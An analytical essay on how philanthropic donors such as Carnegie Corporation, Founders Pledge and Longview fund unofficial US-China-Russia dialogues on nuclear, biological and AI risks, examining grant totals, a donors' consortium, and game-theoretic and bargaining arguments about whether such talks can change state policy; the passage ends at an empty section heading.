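# How philanthropic funders shape cooperation between rival states on extreme risks, and whether it works

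## What donors pay for and how much they spend

Since the Cold War, private donors have paid for some of the contact between rival states that takes place outside official diplomacy. Foundations and wealthy individuals, many of them American, fund unofficial meetings of American, Chinese and Russian experts. They also back people who try to bring policy ideas into government, and start joint projects where governments have none. They aim to reduce extreme risks, which are dangers that could kill a large part of humanity or permanently damage civilisation. The oldest example is full-scale nuclear war, but donors now also worry about engineered pandemics and the loss of human control over advanced AI.

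Donors fund contacts between rivals because the great powers, the few states strong enough to shape world security, hold most of the weapons and build much of the technology in question. In its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving and runs its own funds, treats cooperation between those states as "a precondition for successfully navigating transformative technology." It is much harder to establish whether grants of a few hundred thousand dollars can bring about such cooperation than to establish where the grants go.

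### Official and unofficial talks

Practitioners sort talks between rival states by who attends. Track one is official diplomacy between governments, such as a negotiation over a treaty to limit warheads. In a track two dialogue, experts and former officials from rival states meet unofficially to discuss matters that governments decide. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs one with Tsinghua University in Beijing on AI and national security. A track 1.5 dialogue also includes serving officials. For example, a foreign ministry's arms-control specialist might attend in a personal capacity alongside retired generals and physicists.

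The border between track 1.5 and track two is blurry. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* draws on interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers. In it, dialogue organisers describe an unspoken agreement that each side will brief its own government afterwards, even when no official attended. The labels therefore indicate who attended a dialogue, but give little indication of who later heard what was said. Founders Pledge often uses "backchannel diplomacy" for both kinds, and its estimate of total spending uses that term.

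Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* lists a $400,000 grant to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The grant pays for research and policy advocacy on how states could stop a nuclear war after it has started. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear-weapons scholar at the Martin Center, is working on the project with Kori Schake at the American Enterprise Institute. Lewis is a policy entrepreneur, a person outside or at the edge of government who develops a policy idea and works to get it adopted when an opening appears.

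### What the money buys

In Founders Pledge's experience as a funder, a session of dialogue costs between $100,000 and $300,000. Most of that pays for hotel and conference rooms for about a week and for briefings before and after. Individual grants fall within this range: $100,000 for a US-China dialogue organised by Carnegie China, and €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks that INHR, an American convener, ran with a Chinese arms-control association. Founders Pledge also defends spending on good hotels, business-class flights and subsidised drinks. Nearly every organiser and participant interviewed for its study stressed the importance of meeting in person, and many said the real progress happened in side conversations or at the bar. Chinese participants often read prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more freely outside them. The argument for this spending is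 plausible, but it comes from people whose budgets depend on it.

Grants for promoting a policy pay instead for salaries, research papers, briefings and sometimes a placement in government. Founders Pledge gave $150,000 to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, to support a government placement for work on AI and biosecurity. Another grant, of $50,000, falls between dialogue and advocacy because it paid for roundtables and briefings at which Brookings and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, told administration officials about their talks with Chinese experts.

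Donors also create new projects. In February 2026, three organisations launched a dialogue to reinforce the legal ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, with money from two members of a new funders' consortium (Secure World Foundation, *New International Dialogue Seeks to Reinforce the Outer Space Treaty*, 2026). Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists a $70,000 study of whether middle powers and companies could pool their satellite-tracking data in an independent centre, so that nobody mistakes an accident in orbit for an attack on nuclear command systems.

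Many such projects begin with the donor. In active grantmaking, a funder designs a project and finds people to run it instead of choosing among applications. The Lewis grant came about this way. Founders Pledge staff had researched how to limit nuclear wars already under way, and they worked out the proposal with Lewis. The Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, a forum for dialogue organisers at the US National Academies, also came about through active grantmaking.

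### The main funders

Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, is the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. It is separate from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that it often funds. The foundation reports in *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) that it has made over 620 nuclear grants since 1983, worth about $180 million, or a little over $4 million a year, not adjusted for inflation. Its January 2026 round of twenty grants included $350,000 for the National Academy of Sciences to hold track two dialogues with Russians and $500,000 for the American branch of Pugwash, the scientists' movement that began in the Cold War. Most of the others paid for research, wargames, fellowships and the training of journalists, so a donor's nuclear budget is a poor guide to what it spends on contact with rivals.

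Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs a nuclear fund. According to its *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, it supports track 1.5 and track two dialogues, the training of technical experts for government posts, and research that leaves finished proposals "on the shelf" until politicians want them. PAX sapiens gives grants and runs the Open Nuclear Network, which uses public sources to study nuclear risks. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body concerned with catastrophic risks and global governance, began making nuclear grants jointly with other funders in January 2026.

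The Ford Foundation has funded more general US-China talks. Its records show a $270,000 grant in 2019 for Brookings to organise track two dialogues about "re-conceptualizing" the relationship, and a further $209,000 grant in 2021 for another series of dialogues and research. Neither grant description mentions an extreme risk, so both grants would count as spending on US-China dialogue but not, on a strict count, as spending on extreme risks.

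Spending by two large organisations is harder to count. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in Washington, raises money from donors and spends it on its own projects, so adding its budget to its donors' grants would count the same dollars twice. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is far richer than most of the others. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* reports more than 250 grants and over $400 million from a single fund for catastrophic risks outside its dedicated AI and biosecurity programmes. That total covers many kinds of work, with no separate figure for contacts between rival states.

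The table lists some of the grants that clearly pay for dialogue.

| Year | Recipient | Parties or subject | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Brookings Institution | US-China relations in general | Ford Foundation | $270,000 |
| 2023 | Pacific Forum | US and China, nuclear weapons | Donors whom Founders Pledge advised | $200,000 |
| 2025 | Pacific Forum | US, Russia and China, nuclear weapons and strategy | Founders Pledge | $250,000 |
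| 2025 | INHR | US, China and others, AI and biosecurity | Founders Pledge | $200,000 |
| 2025 | Institute for Security and Technology | Planning for US-China talks on advanced AI | Founders Pledge | $140,000 |
| 2026 | National Academy of Sciences | US and Russia, nuclear risks | Carnegie Corporation | $350,000 |
| 2026 | Inter Mediate | US-China, US-North Korea, India-Pakistan and India-China crisis channels | Carnegie Corporation and Founders Pledge | $440,000 |
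| 2026 | Council on Strategic Risks | Nuclear weapons in space | Carnegie Corporation, Longview and others | $487,000 |
| 2026 | Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and UNIDIR, a UN research institute | AI and nuclear weapons | Founders Pledge | $100,000 |

### How much goes to dialogues

The only estimate of the total comes from Founders Pledge, which says that backchannel programmes involving the United States receive "just $1 to $4 million per year" from philanthropy. At Founders Pledge's own cost per session, that would pay for three to forty meetings a year. The estimate comes without a method or a list of grants, and it appears on a page that invites donations to a Founders Pledge fund and describes the field as among the "most underfunded" in catastrophic risk. A small total helps that appeal. That doesn't make the estimate false, but it is a reason to check it against what donors have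 published.

Founders Pledge's own fund reported $930,000 in 2025 under the heading of diplomatic channels. Of this, $250,000 went to a dialogue among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are partners rather than rivals. The other $680,000 paid for contacts that involve the United States and a rival, including the planning work and the briefings. Carnegie's January 2026 grants to the National Academy of Sciences and to Inter Mediate, a British mediation charity, add $750,000, and the full award for the dialogue on nuclear weapons in space brings the total to about $1.9 million. All these grants became public within roughly a year. The annual figure is lower because some grants run for up to two years, but the total excludes Pugwash, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and all donors who publish little.

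So the estimate is about the right size, though the bottom of the range looks too low. It also depends heavily on what is counted. In January 2024, donors advised by Founders Pledge gave $2.5 million to the Carnegie Endowment for a project called Averting Armageddon, which included US-China-Russia dialogues among other work. If the whole grant were counted, it would make up most of a year's total. MacArthur, which was then leaving the nuclear field, gave $9.2 million of its final grants to what Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* calls continuing complex nuclear dialogue. Recipients included the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine, so "dialogue" there must mean more than closed meetings with Russians or Chinese.

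The estimate deliberately covers only philanthropic spending. Governments and companies also pay for some unofficial talks, so it does not include the full cost of such diplomacy.

### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

Several of these donors now choose projects together. In April 2025 Carnegie launched the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Founders Pledge, Longview, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The members offered up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years, according to *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025).

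The consortium is a looser arrangement than Founders Pledge suggests in describing it as a partnership that "pools resources". *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025), written by two PAX sapiens staff members, explains that Carnegie receives the proposals and passes them to the members, and each member keeps full control over what it funds. A member that likes a project can look for others to match its money. In the consortium's second round, each donor writes its own grant agreement, and no project needs everyone's consent. The $10.2 million was thus the total of separate promises, although applicants used a single form.

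The consortium's first call invited requests for $50,000 to $750,000 and closed at the end of July 2025. *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that twelve of nearly 500 applications were funded, for a total of $5.44 million. The average award was about $453,000. At the launch, Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* had reported a likely minimum of $500,000, but nine of the twelve awards were smaller.

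Longview says the awards came out of "over $68M in promising proposals", and the consortium funded about 8% of that amount. The word "promising" suggests that the total covers only some of the 500 applications, perhaps 150 if they were about as large as the winners. Spread across all 500, $68 million would average only $136,000 each, less than a third of the average award.

Only two of the twelve awards, for the space programme and Inter Mediate's crisis channels, are plainly for dialogue between states. Together they total $927,000, or 17 percent of the money. The Carnegie Endowment's $190,000 project on a "positive strategic agenda" between China and the West may also involve some dialogue. The rest went mostly to wargames, computer models of escalation, research on verification and an open-source estimate of China's nuclear programme. Such work does not need a rival's participation, though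 it can inform talks with one, and some of it might do as much good as a meeting.

The members also contributed very unequal amounts. Carnegie's list of its consortium grants adds up to $2.99 million, 55 percent of the total. Longview contributed to ten of the twelve projects. Founders Pledge is listed beside one, Inter Mediate, where its fund paid about $40,000 of $440,000. Founders Pledge, a founding member, reports the whole $5.44 million in its impact report, although its fund supplied less than one percent of it.

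A second call opened in April 2026 and closed on 29 May, with small grants of $50,000 to $200,000 and large ones of up to $1 million. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) warned applicants that the consortium does not usually favour meetings unless they specify how they will produce "measurable changes" in policy, practice or coordination. That requirement is hard for track two dialogues to meet, because their organisers often cannot say in public who listened. Carnegie expected to announce decisions in late autumn or winter. No awards had appeared by early December 2026, and Longview's account of the consortium in late November gave results only for the first round. Founders Pledge listed three grants in October 2026, of $100,000, $80,000 and $70,000, on AI-nuclear dialogue and on conflict in space. Their size and subjects would suit the new small-grant tier,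 but Founders Pledge does not attribute them to the consortium.

### The wider field

Dialogues are a small part of nuclear philanthropy, which is itself small. The best field-wide average comes from *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) by Alexandra Toma, then head of the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of grantmakers. Using the group's grant database, she estimated that private giving on nuclear issues averaged about $47 million a year from 2014 to 2020, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million. Her essay, in which she urges new funders to step in, also had a sponsor with an interest. According to Founders Pledge's *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*, a fund that Founders Pledge advises paid $2,000 for it. Still, her average is more reliable than the estimate for dialogues because it is based on recorded grants.

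Annual funding varies widely around the average. A forecasting question written around 2022, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, gives yearly totals from the same association's funding map. They rise from $45.9 million in 2016 to $72.9 million in 2017 and $83.7 million in 2018, then fall to $49.8 million in 2019, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. The 2021 figure may be low only because records for that year were still coming in. The 2018 peak is also doubtful, because an article from Carnegie Corporation of New York cites the association's printed index for that year, which gives $37 million for nuclear issues, less than half the map's figure. Different definitions of a nuclear grant could explain the gap, as could different ways of recording multi-year grants, but nobody has published a reconciliation. The figures support an estimate of tens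 of millions of dollars a year, but any claim about a trend needs more care. The number of donors has certainly fallen over the longer run. Persbo and Seyle cite counts of 75 foundations active in international security in 1984 and only 25 in 1994.

Toma compares her total with US government spending in the field, which she puts at $63.4 billion a year, mostly for nuclear weapons. The government spends about $1,350 for every philanthropic dollar, and nearly $16,000 for every dollar spent on unofficial dialogues if the top of their range, $4 million, is used. These ratios show little beyond scale, because a weapons budget buys submarines and warheads, which dialogues aren't expected to replace. A closer comparison would be what a foreign ministry spends on salaries and travel for its arms-control staff, whose work track two meetings supplement. The small philanthropic share also doesn't prove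 that an extra dollar would do unusual good, since there may be few worthwhile ways to spend it.

### Money or projects

In 2025 the Founders Pledge fund received $8.25 million and granted $1.68 million to ten projects. On 3 December 2025 it held $7.46 million, enough for more than four years of grants at that year's pace, although it tells donors that the field lacks money.

Timing accounts for part of the gap. Three quarters of the $10.9 million the fund had ever raised came in one year, and Founders Pledge mentions "strong funding in late 2025". A careful grantmaker cannot place several million dollars in a few weeks. It also has reason to keep some money in reserve for a crisis, when a dialogue might need funding at once. Founders Pledge promised to spend most of the balance "in the coming quarters".

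Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants worth $1.16 million for projects on advanced AI, about $965,000 of it directly from the fund. The recipients test AI models, build common standards for reporting the results, defend Britain's AI safety institutions and coordinate advocacy groups. None of the grants paid for a dialogue between rival states. With the three October grants, the fund's published spending for 2026 comes to about $1.2 million, a sixth of the balance it carried into the year. Any grants it has not yet listed would raise that share.

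The consortium had money for only twelve of its nearly 500 applicants, but the applicants mostly offered research, which is easy to propose. A dialogue needs a convener whom both governments tolerate, participants whom officials will listen to afterwards, and a rival willing to send people of similar standing. Founders Pledge tells funders to look for this convening power when they judge a proposal. Few organisations have it, and a donor cannot create much of it in a year by giving money. The $140,000 for the Institute for Security and Technology in 2025, for example, paid for planning US-China talks on advanced AI in a form that the sitting US administration might accept.

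Nuclear research in general is probably short of money, while dialogues between rivals probably lack credible organisers and willing governments at least as much as they lack money. The unspent balance cannot prove this, since it belongs to one fund in one unusual year, but it does weaken the case that low spending shows urgent need. Donations made to the fund late in 2025 added to a reserve, and their effect depends on what projects the fund's staff can find or help set up.

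## The theory of how a private grant could make rival states safer

The case for these grants depends on four claims all being true. Rivalry between great powers raises several extreme risks at once. Part of that rivalry comes from misperception, or from a lack of channels for correcting it. People outside government can correct some of the misperception or provide some of the missing channels. And governments control so much money and force that even a small change in their policy outweighs the cost of a grant. The claims about the dangers of rivalry and the power of governments are fairly easy to accept, and most of the doubt concerns misperception and what outsiders can do about it.

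### Rivalry and extreme risks

Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* treats conflict between great powers as a "risk factor", something that makes other disasters more likely, and traces five routes from tension to catastrophe. States may fail to cooperate against a shared danger, rush a hazardous technology, or fight a nuclear war. A totalitarian regime may entrench itself permanently, or a war may leave the world too weak to withstand a later disaster, such as a pandemic. Failed cooperation and rushed technology can lead to catastrophe without a war, and they account for most of the risk in Founders Pledge's model.

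Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* calls competition over technology a "root driver" of catastrophic risk. Such competition pushes governments to race for military superiority, suspect their rivals and build secretive bureaucracies. If that is right, easing the rivalry would reduce several dangers at once, whereas a stockpile of protective masks helps against only one.

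Founders Pledge puts the chance of a war at least as large as the Second World War at about one in three over the next hundred years. It reached that figure by weighting three models according to its own judgement of each. One model projects the modern record of about two major wars a century. If such wars came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a hundred years would be about 86 percent, so the final figure depends heavily on the weight given to models with lower estimates. Founders Pledge also used subjective estimates for each step to rank the five routes, so both the ranking and the war figure are informed guesses.

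Rivalry may also reduce some dangers. Governments that hide their weapons research from each other also hide it from terrorists, and fear of a rival's germ weapons can lead them to fund vaccines that would help in a natural pandemic. Founders Pledge concedes that the size of these effects, and in some cases even their direction, is very uncertain. This objection weakens the claim about technology more than the claim about nuclear war, since few people think that hostility between nuclear powers makes nuclear war less likely.

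### The security dilemma in numbers

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival feel less safe, so both arm even if neither wants to fight. Founders Pledge offers the Soviet germ-weapons programme as a possible case. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons, Soviet leaders apparently suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, who worked in the programme and later defected, said he had taken the defensive research that continued at Fort Detrick in Maryland as a sign of hidden weapons work. Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented the programme's expansion. That may be right, but the Soviet government was breaking a treaty it had signed, so it had good reason to keep foreign scientists out of its laboratories.

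A simple game shows when a change in beliefs could stop both sides from arming. Two states each choose whether to arm or show restraint, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state, and the values are the same for its rival with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State arms | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will show restraint. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is worth more only when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be above 2/3.

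Suppose a dialogue raises p from 0.6 to 0.7. The value of restraint rises from 2.4 to 2.8 and that of arming from 2.6 to 2.7, so the state stops arming. If the dialogue had instead raised p from 0.2 to 0.3, the value of restraint would have risen from 0.8 to 1.2 and that of arming from 2.2 to 2.3, and the state would still arm. The same gain in trust can therefore change a state's choice or not. Nobody can observe p, so a dialogue's effect is hard to judge. A series of meetings may have no visible result until the last one changes the state's choice, and until then it looks the same as a series that never will.

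A dialogue might affect payoffs as well as trust. If early-warning satellites let a state react in time when its rival arms, restraining alone might be worth 1 instead of 0. Restraint would then be the better choice at any p above 1/2, and a state with p at 0.6 would stop arming even if it trusted its rival no more than before.

So far each state has preferred mutual restraint to being the only one armed. If arming alone is worth 5 instead of 3, that preference reverses. Even a state that is certain its rival will hold back gets 5 by arming and only 4 by holding back, so it does better to arm whatever it expects its rival to do. Theorists call this game a prisoner's dilemma and the version with 3 a stag hunt, after Rousseau's image of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, only verification or enforcement helps. Inspectors who caught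 a cheat early enough to cut the value of arming alone from 5 to 3 would turn the game back into a stag hunt, where a state that trusts its rival enough does better by holding back.

R. Harrison Wagner argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) that both games are usually inadequate models of the conflicts scholars apply them to. Real governments choose many times and by degrees, and they can watch what a rival does between choices. The numbers show what kind of change in belief could matter, but they don't measure how often real governments are close to the threshold.

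### Whether talk can create trust

Two states that both prefer mutual restraint may still find it hard to achieve by talking. In the table, a state that has already decided to arm gets 3 if its rival shows restraint and 2 if its rival arms, so it too has a reason to promise restraint. A promise alone therefore can't distinguish it from a state that plans to show restraint. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thought communication would easily solve a stag hunt between two states, in which case governments could solve it without a donor's help.

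Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reached a bleaker result. In their model, two states are unsure whether military technology makes it best to arm alone, and each relies on its own slightly inaccurate evidence. A state will arm if its evidence clearly shows that arming alone is best. In one version, a state with slightly more reassuring evidence must allow for a one-in-two chance that its rival has less reassuring evidence and will arm. With the numbers in the table, restraint requires two-thirds confidence that the rival will also show restraint, so this state arms too. The same reasoning then applies to a state with still more reassuring evidence, and so on, until no state shows restraint, even when each is certain that both would gain from it.

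Acharya and Ramsay then let the states talk before they choose. Talking does not change the outcome when only one side can speak and has a limited set of messages, or, under certain conditions, when both sides speak. They acknowledge that in earlier work by Baliga and Sjöström, talk made cooperation more likely between states unsure about each other's costs of arming. Dialogue therefore has better prospects when each side misjudges the other's motives than when neither knows how much advantage a new weapon would give. Part of the uncertainty about the military uses of advanced AI is of the second kind.

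*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) offers a more hopeful reply. It showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals, provided they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for the sake of cooperation. For example, a state might give up a weapon that an aggressor would want to keep. Participants in an unofficial dialogue can't make such a sacrifice for their country, but they can find out which gesture the other side would notice. In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, recommended that the United States explicitly reject absolute versions of victory over China. Only the government can make that statement, but Chinese experts could tell American experts beforehand whether anyone in Beijing would believe it.

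### Rivals who understand each other

There is some evidence that the United States and China misunderstand each other. In a 2023 RAND study of US-China track two work, Amanda Kerrigan, Lydia Grek and Michael Mazarr described a "spiral of hostility" in which officials on both sides grew frustrated when the other side failed to understand messages that seemed clear to them, and took the reaction as proof of hostile intent. Santoro noted in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* that the two governments also had no dedicated talks on strategic nuclear issues, which is why think tanks and universities started their own.

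Sometimes, though, a channel is missing because a government is withholding contact to gain something. Such a government already knows how to make contact. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2023) reported on a meeting of American and Chinese experts after a Chinese warship came within 150 yards of an American destroyer. The main security dialogue between the two countries' military and civilian officials had last met in June 2016. When Americans pressed for more contact, Chinese participants replied that, for political reasons, Washington would have to make a gesture. Thornton and Sparkman (2026) report in *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization* that at the committee's meeting in May 2026, the two sides agreed that unmanaged rivalry was too dangerous but still disagreed about what had caused the tension.

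Fearon's account of war explains why better understanding may not be enough. War harms both sides, so there is nearly always a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger state can expect 60 − 10, or 50, from a war, and the weaker one 40 − 10, or 30. Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off. Fearon argues that two main problems stop rational leaders from finding such a settlement.

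One reason states go to war is that they have private information and reasons to lie about it. A government that exaggerates its strength or its will to fight may get a better deal. In Fearon's basic model, a rival therefore makes the same demand whatever a government says, if the government loses nothing by saying it. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the 1904 war with Russia, Japanese leaders knew that their army was better than Russia believed. They couldn't prove it without revealing how they planned to win, which would have made winning harder. A rival also has reason to discount a retired general's assurance at a conference, since he loses nothing by giving it.

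The other problem is commitment, which can lead to war even when the states understand each other perfectly. Take the same prize of 100 and the same costs of 10, but suppose that whoever attacks first wins with a probability of 70 percent. Each side can then expect 60 from a surprise attack. No division of 100 gives both sides 60, so neither can safely rely on the other's promise of peace. Yet an equal split would leave both better off than a war in which neither had the advantage of surprise. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare and that the advantage of striking first more often makes other causes of war worse. He considers preventive war more important. A declining state may attack because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, and its rising rival cannot commit now to being generous once it is stronger.

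*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both problems to a race for AI that far surpasses human ability. It argues that commitment is the greater danger, because a state might attack before its rival completes such a system. Exchanging views cannot make a promise binding, but experts might still help by designing inspections that would make a promise safer to rely on.

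Powell (2006) clarifies the difference between information problems and commitment problems. A state that doesn't know its rival's resolve faces a trade-off, because a larger offer concedes more but makes war less likely. Reliable information from a dialogue could help it choose a better offer. If the problem is commitment, knowing more about the rival's current intentions doesn't stop the rival from changing them later.

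Fearon's argument therefore limits the donors' claim but does not refute it. Fearon accepts that uncertainty about motives matters in world politics. He also writes about bargaining over things that both sides want, whereas some extreme risks threaten both sides in similar ways. Founders Pledge gives the example of a breakthrough in biology that would help terrorists but add nothing to either state's military power. American experts who warned Chinese colleagues about it would have little reason to lie, and those colleagues would have little reason to suspect them. In theory, unofficial talks should do the most good on such subjects and the least on Taiwan or the military balance.

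### What unofficial dialogues can supply

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a grant is meant to produce its result. Founders Pledge describes seven theories of change for track two (unofficial) dialogues. Most depend on transfer, which means that ideas or information from the dialogue reach the officials who make decisions.

One way a grant could make rival states safer is by funding dialogues in which experts exchange information. An American expert learns something about Chinese plans or fears and briefs officials at home. Analysts there compare it with satellite images, supply-chain data and reports from other dialogues. If it holds up, the government changes its estimate of the threat, and in time perhaps its policy. Assurances are easy to give, even when false, but Founders Pledge offers a partial answer: participants also reveal things they didn't mean to. An observer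 can learn from who attends, who defers to whom, and whether the others respect an AI scientist who worries about safety. Analysts can use these clues without liking anyone involved. Many organisers also cite research into contact between hostile groups, but Founders Pledge doesn't rely on it, partly because it is unclear whether the findings apply to conflicts between states. The theory is weakest at the point where analysts decide what to believe. An agency that already assumes bad faith will discount good news, and a delegation that expects rivals to study its seating order can arrange it to mislead them.

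Contact during a crisis raises the same difficulty, with far less time to check. Founders Pledge imagines a state seeing its rival assemble enough computing power to train a dangerously capable AI model. Experts who know their counterparts from earlier meetings could call them and ask about it. But the scientist who answers may not know or may not have permission to speak, and an unofficial reassurance isn't binding. Even a truthful answer helps only if it reaches the leader before they decide how to respond.

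Dialogues can also solve problems for diplomats, who are busy and often lack technical training. Outside experts can define terms, compare safety practices or look for a technical way around a political dispute, as scientists in the Pugwash movement did over the monitoring of nuclear tests. Founders Pledge calls this a "diplomatic subsidy", by analogy with a theory that lobbyists mostly provide free labour to legislators who already agree with them. In the same way, the experts' work helps officials who already want an agreement, but it can't make other officials want one. Outsiders who can't see classified information may also solve the wrong problem.

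Officials preparing for formal talks sometimes use a dialogue to test an idea. A participant raises it informally, so no government is embarrassed if the other side dislikes it. If the other side shows interest, diplomats can raise it formally. The response reaches officials easily because they are waiting for it. The process fails if official talks never begin, or if a participant overstates how much support the idea has at home. When the idea came from officials, it is also hard to tell how much the dialogue contributed to an eventual agreement.

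These meetings can also prepare people for government. Few experts understand both AI policy and relations with China, so someone who has spent years in the meetings may later take a government job that needs both. They would already know the ideas discussed there, and a foreign colleague who has stayed in touch may be able to tell them when the other government is ready to listen. This depends on appointments, which donors don't control, and an expert who never gets a government job has only an outsider's influence.

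Personal contacts can also survive a change of government. In Founders Pledge's example, an American president loses an election after two years of progress, and the successor has no interest in talks. Former appointees join the unofficial dialogue and keep the work going until their party returns to power four years later. During those four years, though, the new administration has little reason to listen to them, so the dialogue may preserve ideas for a future government but have almost no influence on the current one. Founders Pledge recognises this problem, noting that some dialogues seem to have a slight liberal bias and suggesting that they include more right-leaning participants.

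Founders Pledge considers raising neglected issues the strongest mechanism. Officials spend their days on urgent matters, and a dialogue can bring a distant danger to the attention of several governments at once. If one delegation keeps bringing long research reports, the other may also start its own research to avoid embarrassment. But attention easily fades before it leads to policy. An official may agree that a danger is serious and then return to the crisis of the day, or may dismiss it as a foreign preoccupation. Scientists' worries about a technology might even convince a military planner that it is worth acquiring before a rival does.

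### How ideas reach officials

Peter Jones, who writes about track two as a practitioner, treats transfer as central. In Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015), he explains that dialogues usually influence official diplomacy when ideas, and sometimes people, move from the dialogues into official work. Often the main contribution is to show that a new approach is possible. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), he blames both sides when transfer fails. Officials often don't understand what unofficial talks can do, while organisers don't know the pressures officials face and present their results badly.

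The foreword to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* adds that participants should be people "to whom others will listen when they come home". This is sensible but can conflict with the search for new ideas. Former officials have access partly because they still think much as their successors do, and people with more unusual ideas often have less. If an organiser invites only well-connected people, both sides may repeat official positions, but a better discussion among only original thinkers may never reach an official.

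In a study quoted by Founders Pledge, Dalia Dassa Kaye argues that the main result of unofficial talks in the Middle East is a large network of influential people who are more open to cooperation. Such a network could last for decades and be ready when politics changes, but it could also last that long without changing any policy. A funder who accepts Kaye's standard will therefore count some dialogues as successes even though they fail by Jones's standard.

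RAND's 2023 study is the most relevant to the present rivalry, and the least encouraging. It found that growing mistrust between the United States and China was stifling the impact of their unofficial ("track two") dialogues. If so, dialogues have the least influence when governments most need help. RAND proposed another track two dialogue, on how the two countries could coexist in the long term. This would help if existing dialogues were discussing the wrong subjects, but less so if officials had stopped listening to any of them. RAND also stressed that each side should send people of equivalent rank, which at least makes it more likely that both delegations can reach their own governments.

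The number of steps matters as much as the weakness of any one of them. Suppose a dialogue must produce a useful idea, a participant must take it to the right official, the official must believe it, the government must act on it, and the rival must respond as hoped. If each step had a 50 percent chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the chain would work about 3 percent of the time. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the example shows why good meetings can be common while policy changes are rare. It also shows why Founders Pledge advises funders to ask organisers for a specific plan to brief officials.

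### Why centralised states might be easier to influence

In an open society, a donor can pay think tanks, researchers and campaigners to argue for a policy, but in China this is often illegal or unwise. Beijing may suspect a foreign influence operation, and the donor may understand little about how the government makes policy, or may end up subsidising sensitive technology. Founders Pledge therefore describes dialogue as one of the few ways for philanthropists to influence policy in closed societies. The Chinese participants may be formally non-governmental, but they usually have close ties to the party-state, so they can pass ideas to officials fairly directly.

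Founders Pledge says it was sceptical at first that a closed state might be easy to influence, but it changed its view largely because of *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's book about the Cold War. Evangelista found that Soviet secrecy and centralisation sometimes helped outsiders. The government kept military information so secret that Soviet moderates depended on foreign contacts even for basic figures on the balance of forces. American scientists often knew more about the dangers, while their Soviet colleagues had better access to leaders. A reformer who won over the general secretary could overcome strong opposition from the rest of the system. In the United States, by contrast, a new idea must compete with many others for attention.

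China's political system was modeled on the Soviet one, with a Politburo and a general secretary, and Xi Jinping has concentrated power further. Founders Pledge infers that a few well-placed insiders might matter in China, as in the Soviet Union, though it calls the comparison a major uncertainty.

Centralisation makes a leader's refusal as powerful as their support. Paul Rubinson, a historian whom Founders Pledge quotes, describes Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Gorbachev as especially open to the views of scientists with foreign contacts. The argument depends on Xi being equally open, and Founders Pledge offers no evidence that he is. A foreign organiser also has few ways to know which insiders still influence the leader. An organiser who chooses the wrong ones has few other routes to influence in a highly centralised system.

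China's military position is different as well. Santoro points out that China and the United States have no history of arms control together. Founders Pledge quotes him as saying that Chinese participants share much less than Americans do, partly because China has a smaller arsenal and relies on ambiguity about it. A state with fewer weapons may be safer if its rival can't count or locate them, so secrecy that looks like mistrust to Americans may be a deliberate defence. Better personal relations wouldn't remove that reason for secrecy. Even if an idea persuaded China's leaders, Washington would also have to accept it, and a treaty would need the Senate's consent.

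### Leverage over governments

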